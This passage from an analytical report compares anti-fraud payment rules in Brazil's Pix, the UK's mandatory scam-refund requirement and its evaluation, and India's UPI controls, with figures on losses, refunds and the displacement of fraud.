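The central bank had already begun tightening entry rules, and the thefts sped this up. Banco Central do Brasil's *Voto 184/2024–BCB* (2024), a board paper from the November before the thefts, proposed that only firms with a central bank licence should take part in Pix. The change ended a compromise made at launch, which had let small unlicensed companies join through a sponsor. Unlicensed companies already in Pix had until the end of 2026 to apply for a licence, but after the thefts the central bank brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2026.

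From March 2026, the central bank also allowed only institutions in its four upper size categories to sponsor unlicensed firms, and it excluded all cooperatives. In December 2025, 31 of the 70 unlicensed firms still had a sponsor that did not meet the new rules. They had until 3 March to find another or be removed from Pix the next day.

The penalties also increased. A firm that ignores an order to fix a breach now faces a fine of R$10,000 to R$200,000 a day, depending on its size, for up to 60 days, after which the central bank can suspend it. An expelled firm must wait five years to reapply, up from one.

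Stricter entry has a downside, because open access did what the central bank wanted. Payment institutions, which include many newer competitors to the banks, made 25.5% of Pix payments in 2020 and 50% in 2025. The network still grew from 877 to 926 participants during the first year of tightening, but the toughest requirements only took effect in 2026, so we can't infer from that growth how many small firms they will push out.

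### When the controls caused harm

MED gave criminals a new way to steal. For example, a man sends a bakery R$500, calls to say he paid too much by mistake, and asks for the money back as a new transfer to a key he reads out. After the baker sends it, the man tells his own bank that the original payment was a scam and makes a MED claim. If the bakery's payment provider accepts the claim and there is money in the account, the man gets another R$500 from the bakery. The baker may also get a fraud flag.

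Since 1 September 2026, merchants have had 80 days to contest a return like this, up from 30, according to Correio Braziliense's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir* (2026). Their 80 days start on the day of the return, while a victim's own 80 days start on the day of the payment. The extra time helps a small trader who doesn't check every line of a bank statement, but the man may have emptied his account long before day 80. It is simpler to prevent the loss by using the app's return function, which Pix has had since launch, because a baker who does so sends the money back through the original payment instead of making a separate transfer.

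Wrong flags are harder to deal with. A flag now shuts a person out of Pix at the firm that recorded it, so a mistake can block an honest customer. A security group of industry and user representatives, which advises the central bank, proposed a system for contesting flags. The central bank turned this down but agreed that firms should have to explain every notice they reject. It also sent each firm a list of the flags that firm had recorded, to review if it wished. This leaves correction largely to the firm that made the mistake.

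### What counts as suspected fraud?

Nearly all these controls depend on a firm deciding that a payment looks wrong, and the rules distinguish two levels of doubt. Since launch, a firm with a "well-founded suspicion" of fraud has had to reject the payment. A firm with only a "suspicion" may delay the payment if it is sending the money and must hold the money if it is receiving it. For almost five years the rules set no objective test for either level.

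In a slide from its October 2025 meeting, the central bank called the lack of objective criteria a "problem". It acknowledged in a later report that firms behave differently as a result, and that they let through payments that deserved a closer look, such as large sums outside business hours. If two customers each sent R$8,000 to the same stranger at the same hour, one bank might stop the payment while the other let it through. A lenient firm in the middle of the chain can also end Marta's claim.

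The central bank proposes only minimum criteria, to which firms could add private ones. This weakens the case for leaving the decision to firms, which is that they know their customers and that a published list of warning signs would tell criminals what to avoid. A separate rule from September 2025, which covers payments beyond Pix, requires firms to reject transfers to accounts under well-founded suspicion and again lets each firm choose the factors.

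Setting the minimum took longer than planned. In October 2025 the central bank called it a priority for the rest of that year, but by the following March it had moved the work to the second half of 2026. The bank was also developing a machine-learning model to estimate the probability of fraud for every Pix payment in real time. It had not decided whether it could legally share the scores with firms. It had also yet to issue standard rules for scam warnings, which some banks already show before a payment.

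In September 2026 the central bank announced a package that included new rules on suspected fraud, according to O Dia's *BC altera regras do Pix e reforça medidas contra fraudes* (2026). Some changes applied immediately and others will take effect in 2027, according to InfoMoney's *O BC mudou o Pix* (2026). The package loosened one launch rule by letting the central bank exempt a firm with more than 500,000 active accounts from joining if its customers or business model give it little use for Pix. The other changes were mostly stricter. The central bank will immediately suspend firms in liquidation, and expulsion now takes effect immediately, according to Peduzzi's *Pix terá novas regras para fraudes, cobrança híbrida e contas-salário* (2026). Previously, an expelled firm could stay on the network for another 30 days.

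## How did the UK come to make banks refund victims?

Brazil's central bank could change Pix by rewriting its own rulebook, but nobody in Britain had that kind of control over Faster Payments. Pay.UK, a not-for-profit company, runs the network, and the Payment Systems Regulator, created under a 2013 Act, supervises it. In 2016 the regulator considered making banks refund people who were tricked into authorising payments, but decided against it. It then backed a voluntary refund code, and made refunds compulsory in October 2024, after Parliament changed the law.

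### The complaint and the first refusal

UK law lets a few consumer bodies make a "super-complaint", which the regulator has to answer within 90 days. Which? made one in September 2016. In *Consumer safeguards in the market for push payments* (2016), it argued mainly that banks had little incentive to spend money on finding scammers among their own account holders, because most of the people they protected would be customers of other banks. Which? suggested that banks could either refund every victim who had not acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, or follow set standards for handling risky payments and refund victims when a bank fell short.

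Banks were also slow. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, reviewed a set of telephone scams. It found that 34% of victims' banks had taken more than 12 hours to contact the receiving bank, by which time little of the money was likely to be left.

The regulator accepted much of this in its reply, *Which? authorised push payments super-complaint* (2016). It thought sending banks already had fairly good reasons to protect their customers but that receiving banks had weaker ones. The company running Faster Payments had no rules on protecting consumers from fraud and thought this was outside its remit.

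Even so, the regulator rejected both remedies for the time being because it couldn't show that either was proportionate. It estimated that there were tens of thousands of scams a year, possibly hundreds of thousands. It asked the banks to collect proper statistics, agree on how to respond to reports of scams and work out what information the law let them share. Its caution was reasonable given such poor figures, but the figures were probably poor partly because banks rarely bore the losses.

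### What a name check could catch

In its 2016 reply, the regulator also pointed to an industry plan for a name check, which it thought might be available from 2018. The largest banks offered this check, called Confirmation of Payee, from 2020, though Frontier Economics dates the start of the rollout to 2019. In October 2022 the regulator ordered about 400 more firms to join, and coverage widened in 2023 and 2024 to about 99% of Faster Payments transactions.

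The check works against only some scams. The regulator estimated in 2016 that in 85% to 95% of cases the victim paid the person they meant to pay, who turned out to be a criminal. Someone buying a puppy that doesn't exist may find that the seller's name matches the account. The check helps when a criminal diverts a payment meant for somebody else, for example by sending a house buyer false bank details for their solicitor. These cases are fewer but tend to involve larger sums. One organisation warned the regulator that a match might help scammers by persuading customers that they need not check further.

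### Why the voluntary code fell short

For the other scams, the regulator brought banks and consumer groups together to write a refund scheme, the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code, which took effect in May 2019. Members promised to look for scams, give effective warnings, take extra care of vulnerable customers, and refund victims unless an exception applied, such as when a customer took too little notice of a warning. Members had 15 working days to decide a claim, according to the law firm Freshfields (2024), and customers who disagreed with the decision could go to the ombudsman.

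By June 2023 the code had ten members, which together handled over 90% of authorised push payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023). Refunds in cases under the code rose from 46% of losses, the figure given in the regulator's consultation paper of September 2022, *APP scams*, to 66% for the whole of 2022.

In 2023, banks that had signed the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to fraud, and other banks refunded 17%. The second figure excludes TSB, which had not signed but had promised since 2019 to refund almost all fraud losses. With TSB included, banks outside the code refunded 48%. The gap between 68% and 17% is therefore between banks that had signed and banks that had made no promise at all. The code may not have caused the whole difference, because banks willing to sign may have been more generous anyway.

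Members also applied the code differently. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026), which covers payments made before the compulsory rule began, Nationwide refunded 85% of its customers' losses by value and Lloyds 49%, although both had signed the code. The ombudsman was siding with customers in about half of the scam complaints it decided, which suggests that banks were refusing many people they should have paid.

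The third weakness, which mattered most for prevention, was that the victim's own bank generally paid the refund, even though the code set standards for receiving firms. If Helen's bank had been a member, it might have refunded her £5,000, but Callum's bank, which held the mule account, would usually have paid nothing.

### The legal obstacle

The regulator could already give orders to payment firms and make Pay.UK change its rules. The obstacle was regulation 90 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which treats a payment as correctly carried out if the money goes to the account number the customer supplied, as Helen's did. The UK government's *Government approach to authorised push payment scam reimbursement* records the regulator's position that it could require refunds only if the law changed first.

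The government announced in November 2021 that it would legislate, and the Financial Services and Markets Act became law on 29 June 2023. The Act changed regulation 90 so that it no longer limits what a firm owes under one of the regulator's requirements when a payment follows fraud or dishonesty (Payment Systems Regulator, 2024). Section 72 also ordered the regulator to draw up a refund requirement for Faster Payments, so it could no longer decide, as it had in 2016, that the evidence was too weak to act.

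It then ordered Pay.UK to write the refund terms into the rules of Faster Payments, and ordered payment firms to obey those rules, including firms that reach the network through another bank. Without the second order, the rule would have missed most of the market, because fewer than 3% of regulated financial institutions connect to Faster Payments directly. The requirement covers more than 1,500 firms. The Bank of England adopted matching rules for CHAPS, the system it runs for large payments such as house purchases.

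### What the rule requires

The reimbursement requirement covers payments made on or after 7 October 2024 by individuals, very small businesses and small charities. These are its main terms, from the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025):

- The sending firm must refund the victim within five business days. It can pause the clock while it waits for information, but must close the claim by the end of the 35th business day.
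- The receiving firm must then pay the sending firm half of the required refund.
- Firms need not refund more than £85,000 on a single claim.
- The sending firm may hold back an excess of up to £100.
- The sending firm may refuse a claim that arrives more than 13 months after the last payment to the scammer.

A firm may also refuse to refund a customer who took part in the fraud, or who failed through gross negligence to meet the "consumer standard of caution". Under that standard, customers should take account of a specific warning from their bank or an official body that the payment is probably a scam, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable requests for information, and agree to a police report if the bank asks. Falling for the scam is not in itself a breach. The firm has to prove significant carelessness, and it cannot use its terms and conditions to shift the burden of proof to the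 customer.

The standard of caution and the excess do not apply to vulnerable customers, but the £85,000 cap does. Vulnerable customers include people whose personal circumstances, even temporary ones, make them especially susceptible to harm. A recent bereavement could count, but the firm has to judge whether the person's circumstances contributed to the loss.

The exclusions depend largely on where the victim's money went. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments for unlawful purposes or ordinary disputes with a genuine seller. It also excludes transfers to the victim's own account, including one at a cryptocurrency exchange, unless the evidence shows that somebody else controlled the account. If the caller had told Helen to open an exchange account in her own name, send her £5,000 there, buy cryptocurrency and pass it to him, she would have lost the same money, but neither firm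 would have owed her a refund under the rule.

If she had instead sent the £5,000 to her own account at a second bank and from there to Callum, the rule would have covered the second transfer. Her second bank and Callum's bank would have shared the cost, and her first bank would have paid nothing.

### Who pays for two scams

The table shows a £10,000 scam and a £100,000 scam. In both, all the money goes to one mule account at another firm, and the victim has taken enough care to qualify for a refund. The table leaves out the £100 excess.

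| Loss | Rules and outcome | Victim bears | Sending firm pays | Receiving firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | Before October 2024, bank outside the code refuses | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £10,000 | Before October 2024, code member accepts | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| £10,000 | Reimbursement requirement | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| £100,000 | Before October 2024, bank outside the code refuses | £100,000 | £0 | £0 |
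| £100,000 | Before October 2024, code member accepts | £0 | £100,000 | £0 |
| £100,000 | Reimbursement requirement | £15,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 |

The excess changes these sums only slightly. If the sending firm applies it to the £10,000 scam, the victim gets £9,900 back and each firm pays £4,950. If the sending firm waives it, the victim gets the full £10,000 but the receiving firm still owes only £4,950, so the sending firm covers the extra £100 itself and pays £5,050.

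The new rule caps refunds at £85,000, but the code had no cap, so a victim who lost £100,000 could be worse off than with a code member that accepted the claim. The bank may choose to refund the other £15,000. If it doesn't, the victim can complain to the ombudsman, but would have to argue that a firm was at fault.

The most important change is that the receiving firm now pays half of the refund. Code members refunded 68% of losses in 2023, so a £10,000 scam cost them about £6,800 on average. Under the new rule, the sending firm pays about £5,000 of a valid claim for that amount, so the banks that handled most transfers have about the same financial reason to stop a customer's outgoing payment as before, or slightly less. The receiving firm's cost rose from roughly nothing to about £5,000. This directly addresses the problem Which? had described, because a bank that closes a mule account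 now saves itself money as well as protecting other banks' customers.

Smaller firms had the most to lose from this. Before the rule, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received 19% of consumer Faster Payments by value but 34% of the money lost to scams. Prepay Technologies had the highest rate by value, with £3,132 of scam money in every £1 million it received, compared with £67 at NatWest. The sending banks supplied these figures, and receiving firms disputed whether some of the cases were scams, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

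The equal split is simple, but it can be unfair to a firm that had no sign of trouble. Callum's account was three years old with a clean record, yet his bank would still owe half of Helen's refund. Some of the newer app-based banks had asked for a split that reflected risk. Callum's bank could send evidence, but Helen's bank alone would decide the claim. Joe's firm, further along the chain, would owe nothing, because the rule divides the cost between the firms that sent and received Helen's payment.

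### What critics expected to go wrong

Banks argued that customers who expected a refund would take less care, and that gross negligence was too high a bar for refusing one. They also expected false claims by customers working with supposed scammers, and thought guaranteed refunds would attract more criminals to the UK. Consumer groups answered that nobody wants to be a victim and that refunds would not be automatic. The regulator accepted that it could not rule out careless behaviour, and pointed to the excess and the standard of caution as its safeguards. A £100 excess deters carelessness on a £300 purchase but hardly matters to someone sending £50,000, so the standard of caution is the main deterrent on large payments.

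The regulator also faced objections to its proposed 48-hour deadline for refunds. Even some consumer groups thought it too short to investigate claims properly, so the regulator allowed five business days. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, said refunds alone would not slow the growth of scams, many of which begin on social media or by phone. The regulator agreed that refunds were only part of the answer.

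Smaller payment companies feared that the rule could bankrupt them, and their complaints led the regulator to change the cap on refunds. The first proposal, in September 2022, had no cap. In December 2023 the regulator set one at £415,000, the most the ombudsman could then award, according to FF News' *PSR continues to take bold action on APP fraud*. Some firms replied that a single refund of that size could be far larger than the minimum capital the law required them to hold, and that the risk would drive investors away.

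On 4 September 2024, less than five weeks before the refund rules were due to start, the Payment Systems Regulator proposed cutting the cap on refunds from £415,000 to £85,000, then the limit of the UK's deposit guarantee. It allowed two weeks for replies and confirmed the cut on 25 September. The most a receiving firm could owe on one claim fell from £207,500 to £42,500. Of the 147 replies, 120 wanted to keep the £415,000 cap. Individual consumers sent 100 of the replies, and organisations were evenly divided, according to the regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024).

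The regulator had little evidence for the cut. Nine months earlier it had called the risk to firms' solvency low, and it admitted that the consultation had produced no new evidence to measure that risk. It described the lower cap as a precaution. Under that cap, 99.8% of scams were still small enough for a full refund and about 90% of the money was covered, but the few victims who were not fully covered had lost the most. Tighter payment limits would not have solved the problem, because almost all of the 411 reported scams above £85,000 involved several payments.

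Frontier Economics later tested the main objections against what firms and customers actually did.

### Time to stop a payment

Banks also objected that the law would make them pay for scams without giving them time to prevent the fraud. UK Finance (2022) complained that the next-business-day deadline for making payments left too little time to talk a vulnerable customer out of one. The *Philipp* judgment then confirmed that banks have a duty to carry out their customers' payment instructions.

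Firms got the 72-hour power to hold suspicious payments a little over three weeks after the refund requirement took effect. They need reasonable grounds for suspicion to use it, so they cannot hold every large payment to a new payee just to be safe. In Helen's case, the sum, the new payee and a worried customer on the phone might have been enough to justify a hold.

Banks also had difficulty returning stolen money they had found. The regulator's 2016 reply cites a court case in which HSBC suspected a customer of fraud, sent the money back to the account it came from, and had to compensate the customer because suspicion alone did not justify the return. In 2022, UK Finance was still complaining that the law gave banks no clear way to return stolen money and that banks doing so took a legal risk. Brazil had dealt with a similar gap in 2021 by writing a right of return into the Pix rules. The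 British requirement sets out how firms and the victim should divide any recovered money, but the refund does not depend on recovering it.

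## Did mandatory refunds reduce fraud in the UK?

Frontier Economics, the consultancy that the payments regulator hired to evaluate its policy, estimates that scammers took about 21% less money through Faster Payments in the first year of compulsory refunds than they had at the 2023 rate, a drop of £73 million a year. This is the best evidence so far on whether firms prevent more scams when they have to refund the victims. However, the data end in September 2025, and newer figures suggest that some of the fall may not have lasted.

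### How the evaluators measured the change

The regulator used its legal powers to make 23 payment firms hand over monthly data going back to April 2023. Together these firms handle about 95% of Faster Payments. The evaluators also used 15 responses to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews, 11 with payment firms and the rest with consumer groups, trade bodies and others who deal with fraud.

The evaluators compared fraud across the market with its earlier levels, then checked whether it had fallen most at the firms with the most reason to act under the rule. Comparing firms under the rule with similar firms outside it would have been better, but the rule applied to the whole market on the same day, and Frontier Economics judged that fraud in other countries differs too much to serve as a benchmark.

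Firms had known the main details since December 2023, and some prepared early. The evaluators therefore treated April to December 2023 as "before" and October 2024 to September 2025 as "after", with a transition period in between. Losses also peak every summer, so they fitted this equation to the monthly totals:

Losses in a month = a + b × (transition) + c × (after) + summer adjustments

The terms in brackets equal 1 in the months they describe and 0 otherwise, so *a* represents a typical month in 2023 and *c* the change once the rule was in force. The evaluators estimated *c* at −£6.1 million a month, or −£73 million over a year. Other reasonable choices of transition period gave monthly falls of £5.5 million and £7.0 million, and dropping the summer adjustments gave a fall of £7.7 million.

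The evaluators dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Without that cut-off, recent months would have looked better than 2023 because many victims had not yet reported their losses. The cut-off kept about 80% of the reported losses from 2023, but it excluded many investment scams, which victims often discover late.

### What changed in the first year

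| Scams over Faster Payments | April to December 2023 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam payments per million payments | 122 | 90 |
| Average scam payment | £779 | £749 |

Losses per £1 million sent fell by 36%, more than the 21% fall in total losses, because people were sending more money through the network. There was a clear fall in impersonation scams like the one that caught Helen, as well as in romance scams and fake invoices.

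The number of scam payments fell at first but began rising in April 2025. By June it had reached 44,600 a month, above the 2023 peak. Most of the growth was in purchase scams, in which victims pay, usually small sums, for goods that never arrive. Some firms also told the evaluators that after the firms tightened checks on large payments, fraudsters got victims to send several smaller ones. The average scam claim in July 2025 involved two payments, up from a long-run average of 1.7.

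### Did the refund rule cause the fall?

Before the rule, the firms with the worst records received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total incoming payments, as the firms with the best. The five firms with the highest rates then cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. Outgoing payments followed a similar but less consistent pattern. The five worst firms cut their rates by 43% to 88%, while results at the five best ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% increase.

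This is evidence that the rule caused part of the fall. Receiving firms now owed half of each refund, so those that took in the most scam money faced the largest new bills. If fraud had fallen because the public had become warier or the police had caught more gangs, the cuts would probably have been more similar across firms.

The interviews support this. One firm that had never signed the voluntary refund code told Frontier Economics that it expected its losses to rise to £15 million or £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm called the expected bill "the main driver behind the investment". It began holding suspicious payments for investigation, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. A large bank that had signed the code said the rule had not changed its plans for outgoing payments, but had strengthened the case for spending on finding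 mule accounts. Firms have an interest in telling a regulator's consultants that they responded well, but these two accounts differ as we would expect from the new incentives.

Other causes could have produced some of the same pattern:

- **Weak starting points.** The worst firms often had the least developed controls, so they had the easiest improvements left to make. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, was also pressing them to deal with mule accounts.
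- **The name check.** It reached many smaller firms in October 2023 and October 2024, close to the dates that matter here. But it works against only some scams, so it is unlikely to explain cuts of 52% or more.
- **Payment holds.** The 72-hour power began within weeks of the refund rule, too close for anyone to separate their effects.
- **Chance.** A firm with an unusually bad nine months will probably improve anyway, and a firm with an unusually good period will probably get worse. This may explain some of the increases among the best firms, but it cannot explain why losses fell across the whole market.

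The rule was probably the main reason the worst firms received less scam money. It is much less certain how much of the £73 million the rule accounts for. Frontier Economics calls it a key driver of the fall but could not measure its share.

Some of the new controls were simple. One bank added a sign to its app's home screen showing whether the bank was really calling the customer. The bank said that this, together with new detection rules aimed at the same fraud, cut reported bank impersonation scams by more than 70%. If Helen's bank had offered the sign, she could have checked her caller's story in seconds.

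### Publishing firms' results had little effect

Since October 2023 the regulator has also published fraud and refund figures for the 14 largest banking groups and for the smaller firms that receive the most scam money. It hoped that customers would avoid poor performers and that firms would want to protect their reputations.

Most people the evaluators interviewed did not mention the publication of the figures until asked. Firms used the figures mainly to compare themselves with rivals and to support internal funding requests. Frontier Economics looked at data on people switching current accounts and found no clear sign that the worst performers lost more customers. A few smaller firms worried about bad press or closer supervision, and one interviewee said "nobody wants to be on that list" but still thought the refund rule mattered more. Publication may have helped a little, but the prospect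 of paying refunds had a much stronger effect.

### Did the predicted side effects appear?

Banks had warned that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. Firms rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution. That is weaker evidence of customer care than it seems, because firms have to prove gross negligence, which some consider nearly impossible. One bank told regulators it had rejected no claims on this ground, while another firm rejected 28% of claims by value. Nobody recorded such rejections before the rule, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

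Customer behaviour is better evidence. Repeat claims were already becoming more common before October 2024, and their growth did not speed up afterwards. Only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund policy, so it is unlikely to have changed many people's behaviour by then, though that may change as more people hear about it. Among people who had already received a refund, 53% were confident of getting a refund if they were scammed in future, compared with 25% of those who had never been victims.

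Confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter among the 18 firms that supplied figures, though their value rose only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. All of the increase came from medium and large firms that had not signed the code. The true number of false claims is probably higher than the confirmed number, because they are hard to prove within the five-day deadline for refunds.

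Smaller companies had feared that refunds would bankrupt them. For most firms in the evaluation, the annual refund bill fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue. Three had larger increases, the largest equal to 2.6% of revenue. The evaluators found no clear evidence that the rule had driven firms out of the market, but a year is a short time to look for such an effect.

The late cut in the maximum refund, from £415,000 to £85,000, also cost victims less than expected. In the first year, firms received 108 refundable claims above £85,000 and voluntarily paid £2.9 million of the £8.2 million that exceeded the cap. Victims would have got back another £4.9 million under the higher cap, compared with the regulator's prediction of £30 million a year. The £4.9 million figure will probably grow as victims of large investment scams come forward.

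### Where the fraud may have gone

Fraudsters can avoid the rule by using payments it does not cover, such as transfers to foreign accounts. Losses on scam payments to these accounts were fairly flat from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Claims rose from 3,200 to 11,900. The timing is consistent with fraudsters switching to foreign accounts, since British firms were making it harder to run mule accounts in the UK. But better checks on outgoing payments should also have stopped some transfers abroad, and no one knows how many of the new cases would have happened anyway.

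Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. This is weaker evidence of displacement because the growth began before the regulator settled the rule, and losses fell slightly after it took effect. The totals are also estimates based on 13 firms. Most firms already included these payments in the data behind the £73 million fall, so subtracting the whole increase from that figure would count much of it twice.

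Scams between two accounts at the same firm, which the rule also excludes, rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, though most were small. Total unauthorised fraud barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Within that total, card fraud rose by £44 million, while fraud through online and telephone banking fell by £48 million.

Most people the evaluators interviewed believed that criminals had moved at least some of their activity elsewhere. A 2025 study by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, which Frontier Economics cites, supports this view. It examined 1.19 million posts on cybercrime forums and found that discussion of ways to get around anti-fraud technology increased after firms introduced it.

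### Were the benefits worth the cost?

Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting data. Their total refund bill did not change, because fraud losses fell and firms refunded a larger share of them. Frontier Economics compared the extra spending with the fall in fraud, then added two less certain items.

| £ million a year | If costs are high | If costs are low |
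|---|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | 73 | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −56 | −44 |
| **Net benefit** | **17** | **29** |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims report late | +18 | +18 |
| Rise in scam payments abroad | −39 | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both items** | **−4** | **8** |

The £18 million figure depends on the assumption that scams which take longer to surface fell as much as the others. The £39 million figure is based on blaming the rule for the whole rise in foreign scams, which is probably too harsh.

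The first result also relies on a favourable assumption, that the rule caused the entire fall. The rule would need to have caused about 60% of the fall for its measured benefits to cover the lower estimate of costs, and about 77% to cover the higher one. The evaluators argue that the true benefit is probably larger, since online payments and criminals' use of AI would otherwise have pushed fraud up. That is plausible, but annual losses had already fallen from £485 million in 2022 to £460 million in 2023, before the rule existed. Firms might also have spent some of the money without the rule, in which case its true cost would be lower than estimated.

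The policy roughly paid for itself financially, but the stronger argument for it is the benefits that the table leaves out. Refunds move a loss from a victim to two firms that can bear it more easily, and a higher refund rate was worth about £39 million a year to victims. Scams also do harm that money does not repair. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects. The evaluators estimate that there were about 34,800 fewer scams a year.

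### Why one refund rate is 65% and another 88%

Firms refunded 65% of scam losses after the rule, up from 54% before, according to Frontier Economics. The Payment Systems Regulator's online dashboard (2026) gives 88% for the 18 months to March 2026. The figures differ mainly because they exclude different losses.

The dashboard divides refunds by the value of claims that firms have accepted as at least partly refundable. The evaluators divided refunds by all confirmed scam losses over Faster Payments, including many that the rule does not cover. If Helen's £5,000 had gone through her own cryptocurrency account, most firms would have included her loss in the evaluators' data, which would have lowered the refund rate. It would not have affected the dashboard's rate, because her bank would have rejected the claim.

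The 88% therefore measures how well firms pay the claims they accept, while the 65% is closer to a typical victim's chance of recovering money. The Payment Systems Regulator has also quoted a 97% rate for claims within the rule's scope, which is even less useful for estimating that chance.

Victims' chances of a refund still depend heavily on their bank. Firms that had signed the old code, counting TSB, refunded 73% of losses after the rule, up from 64%. Other firms refunded 35%, up from 16%. Part of the gap comes from how firms record claims and how many of their customers buy cryptocurrency, and part comes from how they judge claims. Five firms rejected 20% of claims by value as ordinary disputes with a seller, while others rejected 2% or less. One consumer group described two victims with the same facts, one of whom got a refund within five days while the other got nothing. The regulator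 has promised to consult before the end of 2026 on more consistent treatment.

### Has the fall lasted?

UK Finance's annual figures show losses to authorised scams rising by 19%, from £484 million in 2024 to £576 million in 2025. These figures seem to contradict the evaluation, but much of the difference comes from how the two sources date scams. UK Finance counts a scam in the year when the firm closes the claim, while the evaluators counted it when the victim paid. If a man buys fake shares in March 2024, discovers the fraud in September 2025 and has his claim closed that year, UK Finance counts his loss in 2025, although he paid before the refund rule took effect.

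Such delays are common in investment scams. Refundee, a company that handles victims' claims, found that victims in 594 cases reported the scam an average of about 18 months after it happened, though people who hire a claims company may not be typical. Investment scam losses rose by 40% to £221 million, according to Professional Adviser's *Advisers need 'robust' scam protections as investment fraud losses hit £221m* (2026). If that figure covers 2025 on the same basis as UK Finance's total, investment scams account for roughly two thirds of the £92 million increase.

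Late reporting of investment scams does not explain everything, however. To check their data, the evaluators regrouped it by claim date and compared it with UK Finance's figures without investment scams, the slowest type to surface. The two matched well, but both had risen. This UK Finance figure was 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Romance scams, which can also take a long time to surface, may account for some of the rise. The other possibility is that fraud itself began growing again in mid-2025, which would fit the increase in scam payments from that April.

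*UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that losses to authorised scams reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2%. With a delay of 18 months, the average investment scam in these figures would have taken place around October 2024, when the rule began. Scams from before the rule can therefore explain less of the increase than they could a year earlier.

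The regulator's dashboard is harder to interpret. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began and up from about £60 million in the third quarter of 2025. But they closed 6% fewer refundable claims than in that earlier quarter, so the average refund grew by more than a quarter. The dashboard includes only scams that took place after the rule began, and large investment scams from the rule's first year are only now appearing in it. Refunds would therefore have risen for a while even if fraud had stayed level.

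Some of the first year's fall in fraud has probably reversed. The claims figures cannot show how much, because they include both old and new scams. To find out, the regulator would need to repeat the evaluators' calculation with scams from late 2025 and 2026, after giving victims the same six months to report them.

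## How did India respond to fraud on UPI?

Brazil gave banks a way to return stolen money, and the UK made payment firms refund victims. For most of UPI's first decade, India's controls focused on verifying that the payer was the account holder. Such checks do little against a caller who persuades the account holder to pay. In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, suggested a compulsory delay on larger transfers. Its draft rules of November 2026 rely instead on tools that are mostly optional for customers.

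### How much of the fraud runs over UPI?

Victims report online fraud to a national police portal, and the Reserve Bank of India published the portal's totals in its April paper. The last column is the average amount of money per report.

| Year | Frauds reported | Money lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | ₹5.5 billion | ₹21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | ₹22.9 billion | ₹33,000 |
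| 2023 | 1.31 million | ₹74.7 billion | ₹57,000 |
| 2024 | 2.4 million | ₹228.5 billion | ₹95,000 |
| 2025 | 2.8 million | ₹229.3 billion | ₹82,000 |

The 2025 total was ₹22,931 crore (about ₹229 billion). Some of the early growth probably came from more victims learning about the portal. Losses then tripled in 2024 and barely changed in 2025, although reports rose by 17%. This might mean that some control had begun to work, but several were introduced at about the same time, and the Reserve Bank does not attribute the slowdown to any of them.

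These totals cover every kind of digital payment, including cards, wallets and older bank transfers. UPI accounts for many of the cases but a much smaller share of the money. India's finance ministry told Parliament in November 2024 that there were 1.34 million cases of UPI fraud worth ₹10.9 billion in the year to March 2024, up from 725,000 cases and ₹5.7 billion the year before. The average UPI fraud cost about ₹8,100, a tenth of the average loss reported to the portal in 2025. The ministry's figures come from banks and the portal's from victims, but that difference can't explain so wide a gap. A control aimed at UPI would therefore reach many victims, but protecting most of the money would take a control on large transfers.

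### What India added before 2026

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, could change the service by sending circulars to its member banks. It limited new users to ₹5,000 in their first 24 hours, which caps what a thief can take by registering someone else's account on a new phone. From the end of June 2025, it required apps to show the payer the recipient's name as held by the recipient's bank. Until then, some apps showed a nickname or a name from the payer's contacts, which a fraudster could influence.

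The most interesting change was that NPCI removed "collect" requests between individuals. These let one user request money from another, who approved the payment by entering a PIN. Fraudsters sent them to strangers and described them as refunds or prizes, so victims entered their PINs believing they would receive money. NPCI first capped these requests at ₹2,000, then ended them from 1 October 2025, though merchants can still send collect requests. Unlike a warning, removing the feature protects people who aren't paying attention, and honest users lost little because they could still ask a friend to pay in the ordinary way.

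The Reserve Bank's own measures applied to all digital payments. It required two-factor authentication, set security standards for banks in 2021 and for other payment operators in 2024, and in 2025 allowed firms to add checks to payments that looked risky. Rules dating from 2017, according to an RBI release of March 2026, limited how much customers could lose to unauthorised fraud. On 28 November 2025 the Reserve Bank issued rules that require banks to get a customer's explicit consent before switching on digital banking, and bar them from making digital banking a condition of getting a debit card, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Issues Final Norms, Bars Mandatory Digital Banking for Other Services*. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026.

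Other measures dealt with the phone call that starts the scam. The telecoms regulator told banks to make service calls from numbers beginning with 1600, so customers could recognise a genuine one. This helps only people who know about the prefix and remember it while a caller is frightening them.

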